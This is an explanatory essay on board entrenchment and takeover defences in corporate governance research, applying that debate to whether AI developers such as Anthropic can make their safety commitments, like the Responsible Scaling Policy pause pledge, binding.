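# Board entrenchment in corporate governance scholarship, and what it implies for binding a company to its safety commitments

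## What it means to entrench a board or a policy

In corporate governance, the study of who controls companies and whom they answer to, entrenchment is any arrangement that makes the people in control of a company, or a policy it has adopted, harder to remove. Scholars have disagreed about its merits since the hostile takeovers of the 1980s. Critics hold that directors who need not fear removal serve their own interests, which makes their companies worth less. Statistical studies provided much of the support for this view and for the idea that good governance simply means stronger shareholder rights. *What Matters in Governance?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) disputes that idea with new evidence. Defenders of entrenchment answer that employees, suppliers and the public have little reason to rely on a company's word if its owners can reverse any decision at the next meeting. Artificial intelligence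 developers have published safety promises since 2023, and the same dispute now bears on whether a company can make such promises binding.

### Who controls a company

Shareholders elect a company's board of directors, normally at an annual meeting. The board chooses and oversees the chief executive, who runs the business. Shareholders may also remove directors and sue them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, pointed out in a 2023 explanation of its own structure that only shareholders have these rights.

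A company's basic rules are in its charter and its bylaws. The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document filed with the state, and changing it generally requires a board proposal and then a shareholder vote. The bylaws contain working rules, such as how to call a meeting or nominate a director. Shareholders can usually amend them without the board's help, and in most companies the board can amend them too. The board's ordinary decisions on budgets, appointments and policies rank below both documents. The board can adopt a policy by majority vote and repeal it the same way the next day.

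Outsiders replace a board either by buying the company or by winning an election. In a takeover, a bidder buys enough shares to outvote everyone else, often by offering shareholders more than the market price, and then installs its own directors. In a contested election, a dissatisfied shareholder, who may own only a few percent of the stock, nominates rival candidates and asks the other shareholders to vote for them. Bidders often combine the two methods by running candidates who favour the sale.

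The prospect of removal matters because of agency costs, which are the losses owners bear because their managers have interests of their own, including the cost of monitoring those managers. A chief executive who buys a rival firm mainly to enjoy running a bigger one imposes an agency cost. The auditor's fee is also an agency cost, since the owners would not need an auditor if they could trust the accounts.

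Researchers commonly use Tobin's Q to test whether protecting managers makes a company less valuable. Tobin's Q is a company's market value divided by the book or replacement value of its assets. If investors value a firm at $12 billion and its assets would cost $8 billion to replace, its Q is 1.5. The ratio mostly reflects what investors would pay, so harm to people outside the company lowers it only to the extent that investors expect the company to bear the cost.

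### Six provisions that protect incumbents

A takeover defence is a rule or contract that makes it slower or more expensive to buy a company or replace its board against the board's wishes. Companies have devised dozens, but six recur in the research because Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2009), in *What Matters in Corporate Governance?*, picked them from a standard list of twenty-four to form the E-index. The index scores a company from 0 to 6 by counting how many of these defences it has. According to Harvard Law School, more than 300 studies had used the index by May 2015.

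- A staggered board is one of which shareholders elect only part, usually a third, each year.
- A limit on shareholder bylaw amendments stops a simple majority of shareholders from changing the bylaws, typically by demanding a larger vote.
- A supermajority requirement for mergers demands more than a simple majority, often two-thirds or more, before the company can merge with another.
- A supermajority requirement for charter amendments sets the same kind of hurdle for changes to the charter.
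- A poison pill lets every shareholder except a hostile bidder buy new shares at a steep discount once the bidder's stake passes a set level, which dilutes that stake and makes the purchase ruinous unless the board withdraws the pill.
- A golden parachute promises senior executives a large payment if they lose their jobs after a change of control. It adds to the buyer's bill, though it also gives the executives less reason to resist.

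Boards adopt poison pills and golden parachutes to prepare for a hostile bid. Harvard Law School describes the other provisions as constitutional because they prevent a majority of shareholders from having its way. The two kinds reinforce each other. If a company has a poison pill and nine directors, three of whom stand for election each year, a bidder cannot safely buy control until the board withdraws the pill, and cannot seat a friendly majority until it has won the elections at two annual meetings in a row.

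### Seats, procedures and rules

Entrenchment can protect a person's seat on the board, a procedure for making decisions, or a rule about what the company will and will not do.

The staggered board protects seats. If rival candidates win 60 percent of the vote at the nine-director company, they take three seats and six incumbents stay. A supermajority requirement for mergers protects a procedure. It does not restrict which company shareholders can merge with, but at a two-thirds threshold, a merger that 60 percent of them support fails. A charter clause that confines a company to running a railway is a substantive rule. Even if shareholders replaced every director, the new board would have no authority to open a hotel until enough shareholders voted to amend the charter.

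A company can have one of these protections without the other. A director with a safe seat faces less outside pressure to abandon a promise but is still free to abandon it. A rule in the charter can remain in force after every director has been replaced, and even after the reasons for it no longer apply. When a board limits what it or later boards may decide, it is self-binding, which is different from defending its members' jobs even where the legal tools look alike.

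Company law limits how far a board may bind its successors. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, gives the current board the power to manage the company, and its courts have struck down measures that took that power away from future boards. Courts are more likely to uphold restrictions that shareholders approve in the charter.

### Why bind a board on safety

The case for binding a board on safety begins with the harm a company can do to people who cannot bargain with it. Anthropic argued in 2023 that customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate terms that reflect how a company's conduct affects them, but the general public has no contract through which to do so. Economists call such harm to third parties an externality. Anthropic expected AI to produce enormous externalities, including threats to humanity, and observed that corporate law's main accountability mechanisms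 push directors toward shareholders' financial interests.

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit and the interests of the people it affects alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic did not think that was enough. This legal form lets directors consider the public, but the public can neither vote them out nor sue them.

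Timing makes the problem worse. A promise to halt dangerous work is easy to make, but it becomes much harder to keep once the company has a valuable model half finished, competitors are releasing theirs, and investors are waiting. Directors who foresee this have a reason to commit the company in advance, and outsiders have a reason to ask how firmly it is committed.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

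Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a safety framework, meaning an AI developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a stated level. Version 1.0, effective September 19, 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens, with stricter conditions at each step (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build stronger models ran ahead of its ability to meet the safety procedures for their level. It also undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. At the time, it rated its best model, Claude 2, below the level that would require the stricter measures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

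Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) kept the pledge but added more qualifications. The company would pause training of a comparable or stronger model until its security was adequate, and as a last resort would delete a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

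Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective February 24, 2026, removed the general pledge. In it, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of others from what it believes the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. It wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own (roughly, one able to compress two years of AI progress into one), it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, though only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Anthropic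 has not promised to stop in a close race against less careful rivals, because neither condition would be met.

Much of Anthropic's replacement for the pledge is procedural. The company will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some circumstances, submit it to outside reviewers. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals impose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can elect some of the directors, must also approve.

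Anthropic made the amendment through the process it had set up in 2023, under which the board approves changes after consulting the Trust. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the board approved version 3.0 unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarizes a TIME report.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because some models had come close to a danger threshold and it could not tell whether they had crossed it. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, and an extensive laboratory trial did not settle the question. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and doubted that one company could meet the requirements at the higher levels. It noted that the research institute RAND calls its own top standard for securing model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic had considered defining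 the higher levels so that compliance would be easy, but decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Anthropic's main argument in its new text is about competition. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Slashdot. Yet Anthropic conceded in the policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the pledge on the basis of a forecast.

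In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and stresses that his views are his own, describes it as primarily a correction of design flaws, one he had been urging for about a year. He saw no plausible way to secure the next generation of models against state-backed attackers in time without a pause that might last years, and he thought it would be a mistake for Anthropic to take such a pause alone. He argues that a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing if its drafters foresaw the future well, but otherwise gets in the way of doing the right thing.

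He adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and the 2025 footnote supports this. But one reader, in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them to a mast. The image comes from Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asked whether the company had broken its promises. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

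Other developers' frameworks are mostly looser. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Most of the companies use phrases like "may consider" for significant steps such as a pause, often without making clear who has the final decision. Some had weakened commitments between versions without a clear justification. The scores are based on what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do.

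Anthropic's pledge was a substantive rule with very little entrenchment. Anthropic had called the policy a formal directive of its board, and a board can rewrite its own directives. The Trust's powers are much more firmly entrenched, because without the trustees' consent only a large supermajority of shareholders can alter them. None of the six takeover defences would have saved the pledge, because no bidder or rival slate had taken control of the board that voted to drop it. By July 8, 2026, the company had issued four further versions of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the latest being version 3.4.

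## The case against: protected boards serve themselves

Critics of entrenchment start by noting that scattered shareholders struggle to vote out a board. Someone with a few hundred shares who funds a rival campaign pays the whole cost and gets almost none of the benefit, so hardly anyone tries. The Cato Institute's *The Mythical Benefits of Shareholder Control*, though critical of shareholder power, accepts that such campaigns are difficult and expensive, and adds that directors can spend the company's money on keeping their seats. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means had already called shareholders "subservient" to directors in 1932. The critics argue that the threat of a takeover gives managers a reason to serve shareholders when elections do not, and that takeover defences weaken that threat.

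### The market for corporate control

Manne (1965) named the idea in *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control*. His premise was "a high positive correlation between corporate managerial efficiency and the market price of shares". If managers run a company badly, its shares fall. Someone who expects to run it better can then buy control cheaply, replace the managers and profit when the price recovers. The small shareholders only have to sell their shares, so they do not need to organise. Managers who know this have a reason to run the company well even if no bidder ever appears.

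Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) explains why managers act against shareholders' interests. McChesney reprints it as a statement of the underlying problem in *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control*, an anthology that shares Manne's title. If a founder who owns an entire company spends $100,000 of its money on a grander office, he bears the full cost. Once he has sold 70 percent of the shares, the same office costs him only $30,000, so he will want more such things. Investors foresee this and pay less for the shares, which gives the founder a reason to reassure them, perhaps by accepting an outside auditor or contractual limits on what he may do. Jensen and Meckling called the expense of such reassurance bonding and counted it as an agency cost, along with the owners' spending on monitoring and whatever loss remains after both.

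Their theory therefore allows for managers who accept limits on their own power. But the limits Jensen and Meckling had in mind protect investors, whereas a poison pill or a staggered board restricts what investors can do.

Managers can also protect themselves without any of the formal defences that the E-index counts. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1989 that managers invest in businesses that they can run better than any likely successor. A chief executive who made his career in railways might buy more railways even when other investments would earn more, because a replacement would manage those assets less well. Shareholders then lose money whether they keep him or remove him, and he can ask for higher pay and more freedom.

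### A bid that pays and a bid that does not

Suppose a company is worth $80 million under its present managers and would be worth $100 million under better ones. A bidder must offer $88 million to win over the shareholders and spend another $4 million on lawyers, bankers and financing. It would pay $92 million for a company worth $100 million to it, so it makes the bid and gains $8 million. The shareholders also gain $8 million, because their shares were worth $80 million before.

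Now suppose the board adopts a defence that raises the bidder's expenses from $4 million to $15 million. The purchase would cost $103 million, and the expected gain of $8 million becomes a loss of $3 million. The bidder stays away, so the shareholders lose their premium and the company goes on wasting $20 million of its potential value. A defence can have this effect without making a takeover impossible, because at a price of $88 million, any expenses above $12 million will deter the bid.

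The defence also harms companies that never receive a bid. If bidders must pay 10 percent above a company's current value, as in this example, and have expenses of $4 million, a bid becomes profitable once that value drops below about $87 million. Managers who want to be safe must keep it above that level. When the defence raises expenses to $15 million, the threshold falls to about $77 million, so managers can waste roughly another $10 million before anyone has a reason to remove them.

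Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor who helped design the E-index, is the most persistent academic critic of takeover defences. In *The Case Against Board Veto in Corporate Takeovers* (2002), he calls the slackness before a bid arrives "ex ante" agency costs and the losses afterwards "ex post" agency costs. He observes that a board can cause an ex post loss without blocking a bid, by using its power to obtain favours for the managers instead of a higher price for the shareholders.

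### What a board should do when a bid arrives

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in 1981 that the target's managers should do nothing in response to a takeover bid. In a passage Bebchuk quotes, they wrote that "even resistance that ultimately elicits a higher bid is socially wasteful", because the target's shareholders gain only what the bidder's shareholders lose. In the example, the bidder would break even at $96 million, so a stubborn board might extract up to $8 million more. That money would pass from one group of investors to another without improving how the company is run. Bidders who expect to give up most of their gain also have less reason to look for badly run companies.

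Bebchuk would not go so far. He would give the board time to look for alternatives and make its case before shareholders vote on the bid. If directors on a staggered board lost one election fought over a bid, he would have the courts make them withdraw their poison pill, so that the bidder would not have to wait a year to win a second election. He accepts that directors may know things about the company that shareholders do not. But directors can share that knowledge or recommend rejection, and shareholders can then decide how far to defer to them, weighing their expertise against their interest in keeping their jobs. A board veto would take that decision away from shareholders. He also thinks a board can bargain without a veto, as lawyers do when they negotiate settlements for clients who remain free to accept any offer.

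Some of the evidence he gathers concerns managers' motives. James Cotter and Marc Zenner found that managers were more likely to resist a bid when they held fewer shares and so had less to gain from the premium. Jay Hartzell, Eli Ofek and David Yermack found that chief executives accepted lower premiums for their shareholders in deals that gave the executives themselves special payments or senior posts at the acquiring company.

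He also reports large shareholder losses when boards defeat bids. Cotter and Zenner found that targets' shares fell by 21 percent on average after managers defeated an offer. Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian studied hostile bids made between 1996 and 2000 and estimated that, over the thirty months after the bid, shareholders of targets that were sold earned 54 percent more than shareholders of targets that stayed independent. Neither figure isolates the effect of the board's decision. Part of the 21 percent fall presumably reflects the share price losing the takeover premium once the offer ended. The targets that stayed independent may also have differed from the others in ways that affected their later returns.

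### When the market is wrong

The theory depends on Manne's premise that share prices reflect how well managers are doing, and on bidders being right about what they buy. Suppose the company in the example turns out to be worth only $75 million in the bidder's hands. The target's shareholders still collect their $8 million, but the bidder's own shareholders lose $17 million, leaving the two groups together $9 million worse off. *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, a review of the evidence on mergers, concludes that the market for corporate control "produces no meaningful benefits at all". An agency-cost theorist can reply that managers who overpay for other companies are themselves building empires at their owners' expense. A study by Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie, which Bebchuk cites, found that companies with staggered boards were more likely to make acquisitions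 that the stock market judged to be bad. This explains the bad takeovers, but it also means that the managers who are supposed to discipline others through takeovers need discipline themselves.

The other half of the objection concerns long projects. A research programme may depress profits for eight years before it earns anything, and outsiders may be unable to tell it from waste. If impatient shareholders can remove the managers in the second year, the managers may cancel the programme. Leo Strine, then a senior Delaware judge, worried that shareholders do not have to "eat their own cooking", because they can sell before the consequences arrive. Martin Lipton, the lawyer who invented the poison pill, and Steven Rosenblum proposed that shareholders elect directors only every five years.

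Bebchuk's full reply is *The Myth That Insulating Boards Serves Long-Term Value* (2013). He accepts for the sake of argument that activist investors (shareholders who buy a stake to press for changes) all plan to sell early, and that share prices are often wrong. He also accepts that managers under pressure may make poor long-term investments. In a model by the economist Jeremy Stein, shareholders cannot see how much managers are investing for the future, so managers invest too little. But Bebchuk and Lars Stole showed in 1993 that managers can also invest too much. If shareholders can see how much a company spends on a long project but not how good the project is, managers overspend to look confident.

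Bebchuk argues that even those concessions do not justify protecting boards. He sorts the demands activists might make by their effects on the short-term share price and the company's long-term value. Defenders of protection worry about demands that raise the price now but reduce value later, such as cutting useful research to pay a dividend. But impatient investors also profit from changes that raise both, such as dismissing a chief executive whom everyone considers incompetent. Even in an imperfect market, the share price can reflect the benefit of such a change. And an activist who wants to sell at a higher price must find buyers willing to pay it, who will then bear any later losses.

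Protection also has long-term drawbacks. A board that shareholders cannot easily remove has less reason to avoid slack, needless acquisitions and excessive pay, and it may leave a poor chief executive in place for years. Bebchuk cites Olubunmi Faleye's finding that chief executives' departures depended less on company performance at companies with staggered boards. He argues that whether the drawbacks outweigh the benefits is an empirical question, and that defenders of protection had offered experience and anecdote instead of data.

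His main evidence comes from a study he did with Alon Brav and Wei Jiang of about 2,000 interventions by activist hedge funds between 1994 and 2007. Share prices rose about 6 percent when the interventions became public. The shares did not do badly over the next five years, which suggests the gains were real. They also did not do badly in the three years after the activists reduced their stakes, which suggests the funds had not pushed up the price and left others with the loss. In the third, fourth and fifth years, the companies performed better on average than they had before the intervention. He also cites studies that link more takeover defences to a lower Tobin's Q.

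Bebchuk also looks at how investors behave when their own money is at stake. Public pension funds must pay benefits decades from now, so they have strong reason to protect long projects, yet they generally support annual elections for the whole board. In 2012, proposals to abolish staggered boards won more than 80 percent of the votes cast. Owners of other kinds of business could also promise their managers long, secure tenures if doing so benefited them. Bebchuk concedes that it might sometimes be in owners' interests "to tie their own hands", but he knows of no significant use of such arrangements outside public companies.

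The study of activists has a weakness, which is that activists pick companies that have been doing badly, and some of those would have recovered anyway. Bebchuk describes research on factories in which productivity fell for two years before an intervention and rebounded in the two years after it. He credits the intervention, but an ordinary recovery would look the same. Cremers and colleagues (2017) reached the opposite conclusion, that hedge funds' gains from activism "come at the expense of long-term firm value". Strine (2014), in *Can We Do Better by Ordinary Investors?*, complained that Bebchuk had grouped many different thinkers together as "insulation advocates", and that Bebchuk's first version had included Strine himself.

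Bebchuk claims only that existing or higher levels of board protection do not help shareholders in the long run, not that boards should have no protection. He also sets aside arguments for protecting boards for the sake of employees and other stakeholders, which he had addressed in other work. His 2013 essay is a strong answer to directors who say that protecting them from shareholders is for the shareholders' own good, but it does not settle whether a company should be able to make binding promises to people who own no shares in it.

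### The case against a board that binds itself

Some objections to self-binding apply even if no one ever tries to buy the company. One is that today's directors know less than their successors will. An unbound board can still follow an old policy if it agrees with it, so binding changes the outcome only when later directors would choose differently. A critic would say those are the cases in which the old rule is most likely to be wrong. Holden Karnofsky defended the end of Anthropic's pause pledge on similar grounds. The argument is strong when later directors disagree because of something they have learned, but much weaker when the promise has just become expensive to keep.

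Directors may also write rules that suit themselves. When Quickturn Design Systems received a hostile bid in 1998, it already had a "dead hand" poison pill, which only the directors who had installed it, or successors they approved, could withdraw. The board replaced it with a version that made a newly elected board wait six months before withdrawing the pill to allow a sale to the bidder. The new rule was written as a limit on Quickturn's future boards, but in practice it restricted the people trying to replace the current directors. Delaware's Supreme Court struck it down because it took essential powers from the new board. But a board can draft a restriction more carefully, and shareholders may find it hard to tell whether directors made a commitment for the company's sake or their own.

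Another objection is that a board that promises to serve many groups is hard to hold accountable. If a board deciding what to do with an unprofitable factory answers only to shareholders, they can ask whether its decision made the company more valuable. If it also answers to workers, customers and the town, it can justify closing the factory as good for shareholders, keeping it open as good for workers, or selling it as good for customers, so nobody can show that the directors failed. Bebchuk argued in 2002 that the dispute over vetoes offers "a choice between more and less power to managers" rather than a choice between shareholders and stakeholders. He doubted that managers' interests overlap enough with stakeholders' for the extra power to do stakeholders much good.

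This objection applies most clearly to broad duties that let the board decide how to balance competing interests. Outsiders can check whether the board has honored a specific promise, such as keeping a named factory open until 2030. But such a promise is more open to the objection that the directors in 2028 will know more about the factory than those who made the promise.

### What large investors now ask of boards

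The Council of Institutional Investors, an American association whose members include many pension funds, has written part of this case into its governance policies. Its asset-owner members approved two amendments on 10 March 2025 (Bolger, *CII Updates Reincorporation & Shareholder Voting Rights Policies*, 2025). The council's *Responding to Stealth Dual-Class Stock* (2025) gives the text. Under the new policy 2.6c, boards should not sign contracts that greatly weaken or remove their power to supervise managers independently, such as agreements that assign decision-making rights out of proportion to economic ownership on matters central to the board's responsibility. A company that has such an arrangement should, under the policy, disclose it clearly to investors when they decide whether to invest and how to vote.

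The companion amendment, to Policy 3.3, extends the Council's long-standing rule of one vote per share. The Council already opposed dual-class stock, in which insiders hold shares with extra votes. It now also opposes any other structure that similarly separates voting rights from ownership.

*Misalignment Under the Radar* (2024), a paper from the Council's sister organisation, the CII Research and Education Fund, explains what prompted the change. It describes nine ways to give insiders outsized control without issuing a second class of shares. One is the side agreement, which a company usually signs with its founders or early investors before going public. Such an agreement may guarantee them board seats even if they own little of the company, and the disclosure rules for it are weaker than those for a charter or bylaws. In some respects, the paper argues, guaranteed seats give insiders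 more control than high-vote shares would, because a holder of such shares with less than half the total vote cannot be sure of electing anyone. Insiders may also prefer a less visible arrangement because investors tend to pay less for companies with dual-class stock. The paper acknowledges the opposing view that companies and investors should be free to design the governance that fits them, and that the market will punish bad designs.

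The Council objects mainly on the grounds of agency costs. It argues that these arrangements harm long-term owners by insulating insiders from shareholders, and that a responsible board does not sign away its power to decide. It also argues that investors need to know who really controls a company before they buy its shares or vote on its directors. These are reasons of principle, and the Council's announcement includes no new test of whether such agreements reduce a company's value. Its policies are recommendations that do not bind even its own members.

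The Council went further in the spring of 2026. Narita and Crowe (2026) report in *Reaffirming the Fundamental Right to Shareholder Proposals and Enhancing Board Accountability* that its policies now describe the ability to submit and vote on shareholder proposals as "a fundamental right". In another policy, reproduced in *CII* (2026), a notice on TheCorporateCounsel.net, the Council opposes any action meant to reduce accountability to shareholders.

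As worded, policy 2.6c allows some kinds of commitment, such as a safety policy that a board adopts by its own resolution, because the board has not given a decision to anyone else. But if the board signs a contract that gives a body with no shares a veto over which products the company may release, it has assigned a central decision to someone with no economic ownership. The policy makes no exception for a body that uses its veto to protect the public.

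## The case for: a company that can be overturned cannot make promises

Defenders of binding rules say that critics, who argue that such rules mostly preserve old mistakes, judge them too late. By the time directors want to drop a promise, other people have trained, bought equipment or turned down jobs because of it. If those people had expected the company to drop it, they would have done none of those things, and the company would have been poorer from the start.

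### A promise that is best to make and best to break

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but is no longer the best one to carry out once people have acted on the announcement. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed the problem for government policy in 1977. *The Shareholder Value of Empowered Boards* (Cremers and Sepe, 2016) applies it to companies and illustrates it with bank rescues. A government wants banks to believe that it will let them fail, so that they lend carefully. But when a large bank is about to collapse and bring down others, rescuing it does less damage than letting it fail. Bankers can foresee this, so they take the risks anyway. Even an honest, well-informed government faces this problem if it makes the best choice available at each moment.

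A company can face the same difficulty with a single employee. Suppose she can spend $10,000 learning to run a machine that only her employer owns. Her skill will create $30,000 for the company and is worth nothing anywhere else. The company promises to pay her an extra $18,000 once she has learned. If it keeps its promise, she gains $8,000 and the company gains $12,000, for a total surplus of $20,000.

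After she has learned the skill, the company could pay her 5 instead of 18. She would probably stay, because no other employer would pay anything for the skill, and the company would keep 25 rather than 12. Her present managers intend to pay the 18, but a new owner might not. If *p* is the chance that the company defaults and pays 5, she expects to receive 18(1 − *p*) + 5*p*, or 18 − 13*p*. This covers the 10 she must spend on learning only if *p* is below about 0.62. At *p* = 0.7 she expects 8.9, so she does not learn and the surplus of 20 is lost. At *p* = 0.2 she expects 15.4 and learns the skill.

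Shareholders lose from this too. They expect to make 14.6 from her training if the chance of default is 0.2, but nothing if it is 0.7, because then there is no training. They would therefore pay beforehand to make default less likely, even though they would profit from a default after she has trained.

The company could promise her more. Even at a default chance of 0.7, an offer of 22 would raise her expected pay to 10.1. But the company would then gain 17 by breaking its word, up from 13, so it would be more tempted to default. If the company paid her in advance, she could take the money and learn nothing. An enforceable contract would solve both problems if a court could judge how well she had learned, but much useful work is too hard to describe in a contract.

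### Takeovers as breach of trust

Employees and suppliers often rely on unwritten understandings with a company, which economists call implicit contracts. Shleifer and Summers (1988), in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, give the example of a contractor who buys equipment suited to one oil company's site, trusting the company not to push down his price afterward. They also describe a young employee who accepts being paid less than the value of what she produces because she expects to be paid more than that value when she is older. Once she is older, the company can raise its profits by dismissing her.

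Shleifer and Summers argue that shareholders make such promises believable by choosing managers who will keep the company's word even when breaking it would be profitable, and then entrenching them. A family heir may have grown up believing that the firm should look after its workers. A manager who has risen through the company over twenty or thirty years has been helped by the people whose claims he will later have to honour. Shleifer and Summers think shareholders may have wanted weak control over such managers from the outset, since they may have no other way to commit themselves, whereas critics see that weak control as a failure of governance.

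A hostile takeover removes the managers whom employees and suppliers trusted. The new owner has promised them nothing, so he can cut wages or close the plant, and the share price rises. On this account, part of the takeover premium is money that employees and suppliers would otherwise have received. The theory requires the takeover to be a surprise, because employees who saw it coming would not have relied on their managers' good character to protect them.

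Shleifer and Summers use a simple example to show why wage cuts may be a likelier source of the takeover premium than better management, which is the source that advocates of the market for corporate control credit. A firm sells $100 of goods a year, pays fourteen workers $5 each and spends $20 on materials. That leaves a profit of $10, and with a cost of capital of 10 percent the firm is worth $100. If its managers put half the profit each year into projects worth only half what they cost, the firm's value falls by 25 percent. If they instead overpay the workers by 5 percent, it falls by 35 percent. Payroll is so much larger than profit that a modest pay cut can be worth more to a buyer than an end to wasteful investment.

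Shleifer and Summers mainly test their argument on Carl Icahn's 1985 takeover of the airline TWA. They estimate that Icahn paid a premium of $300 million to $400 million over what the shares were worth before he began buying. Afterwards the airline saved about $100 million a year on pilots, $50 million on machinists and $60 million on flight attendants. Shleifer and Summers treat $200 million of these annual savings as permanent and discount them at 25 percent, a high rate that reflects how risky the airline was, which gives a present value of $800 million. After subtracting the value of the shares and profit rights that employees received in exchange, they get $600 million, one and a half times the upper estimate of the premium.

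These figures show that a takeover can move a lot of money from workers to shareholders, but not that anyone broke a promise. Shleifer and Summers concede that TWA fits their model poorly, because its managers had bad relations with the unions and apparently resisted Icahn to keep their own jobs. They also suspect that the takeover made the airline more efficient.

Some losses benefit no one. The median price of a used home around Youngstown, Ohio, fell by 23 percent between 1980 and 1981, after mass layoffs at Youngstown Sheet and Tube, a steelmaker that had changed hands twice, and at other local mills. Shleifer and Summers calculate that homeowners may have lost more than $1 billion, none of which went to shareholders, though they attribute only some of the layoffs to the takeover.

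Two economists disputed the theory in comments printed with the chapter. Oliver Williamson thought that managers had paid high wages to avoid conflict with the unions while regulation or weak competition let them afford it. When deregulation exposed the airlines to cheaper rivals, someone had to cut wages, and the old managers were unwilling. On his account, the savings eventually reach customers as lower fares. Bengt Holmström objected that if shareholders can appoint trustworthy managers, they should also be able to dismiss them when breaking the promise becomes profitable, and they would then not have to share the gain with a raider. The decision to break the promise has, in his words, "merely moved one step up" to the shareholders.

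Holmström's objection shows that the theory works only if entrenchment protects the board from the company's own shareholders as well as from outside bidders. Otherwise, the employee has no reason to rely on that protection.

### Shareholders who cannot promise to wait

Managers also rely on shareholders' patience, which shareholders may be unable to promise. *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia* (Stein, 1988) models a company whose shareholders have imperfect information about it. Suppose the company is worth $100 million and has a research programme that will depress profits for some years. Shareholders see only the poor profits and value the company at $70 million. A bidder who knows more offers $80 million, and they accept because the offer is above their own valuation, losing $20 million. A manager who sees this coming may cancel the programme to keep profits up. According to Stein,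 the size of the problem depends on what shareholders believe, how much inside information raiders have, and how much managers want to stay in control.

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that the problem can persist even when investors know that managers give up good investments to boost current earnings. Investors in this second model discount the earnings they see to allow for this. An honest manager would suffer the same discount without inflated earnings to offset it, so every manager keeps inflating them.

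Bebchuk replies that managers may also invest too much in order to look confident, so we cannot tell from theory alone which error is more common. *Corporate Governance and Innovation* compares patents filed under different state takeover laws and finds that innovation is strongest where the law either barely hinders takeovers or effectively deters them. If that is right, moderate protection may be worse for a company than either weak or strong protection.

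Cremers and Sepe combine the problems of impatience and broken promises. They describe the relationship between shareholders and managers as a long-term contract that shareholders can renegotiate whenever they like, by voting out the board or selling to someone who will. When profits fall, shareholders cannot tell a bad manager from a good project that has not yet made money. They might all be better off if they could promise to wait, but none can promise for the others, or for whoever buys the shares next. In a 2015 presentation, *Staggered Boards and the Firm Value, Revisited*, they describe anonymous markets as "incapable of making long-term commitments".

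They call this the limited-commitment problem. Suppliers and large customers face it too, because a new board may change the company's strategy. They respond by charging more or investing less in the relationship, and the shareholders bear the cost. A board that shareholders cannot quickly remove can commit them as a group. Cremers and Sepe support the theory with regressions in which companies rose in value after adopting staggered boards, and propose making such boards close to mandatory.

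They also argue that companies have other ways to restrain managers, such as pay schemes, friendly acquisitions and legal liability, but no comparable remedy for shareholders' inability to commit. That goes too far, because a supplier can ask for a ten-year contract with a penalty, and an employee can ask for guaranteed severance pay. Staggered elections also protect commitments for too short a time to support the argument. A determined majority of shareholders can usually take control of the board at the second annual election, while a research programme may take eight years and an employee's reward may fall due in fifteen.

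Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani made a related argument in 2016 about founders who keep control of the companies they take public. A founder may believe that her plan will enrich every shareholder but be unable to prove it to them. If they could replace her whenever they had doubts, they might stop the plan before it could succeed. Investors therefore accept her control, and the agency costs that come with it, in exchange for a share of the returns if she is right. This arrangement commits the investors to a founder who remains free to change her mind.

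### Shareholders who tie their own hands

Shareholders might choose to be bound by a commitment that serves them. *The Shareholder As Ulysses* (Stout 2003) makes this case by comparing them to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast. The law professor Lynn Stout contrasts two accounts of what a board is for. In the usual account, which she calls the monitoring model, shareholders hire directors to watch the executives. She thinks this explains why a company would want expert watchdogs, but not why shareholders would hand control to people who may lawfully ignore their wishes. In the account she prefers, the mediating model, shareholders also want the board to restrain them, because they can persuade lenders, executives and workers to put more into the company by giving up some of their own power to take money out.

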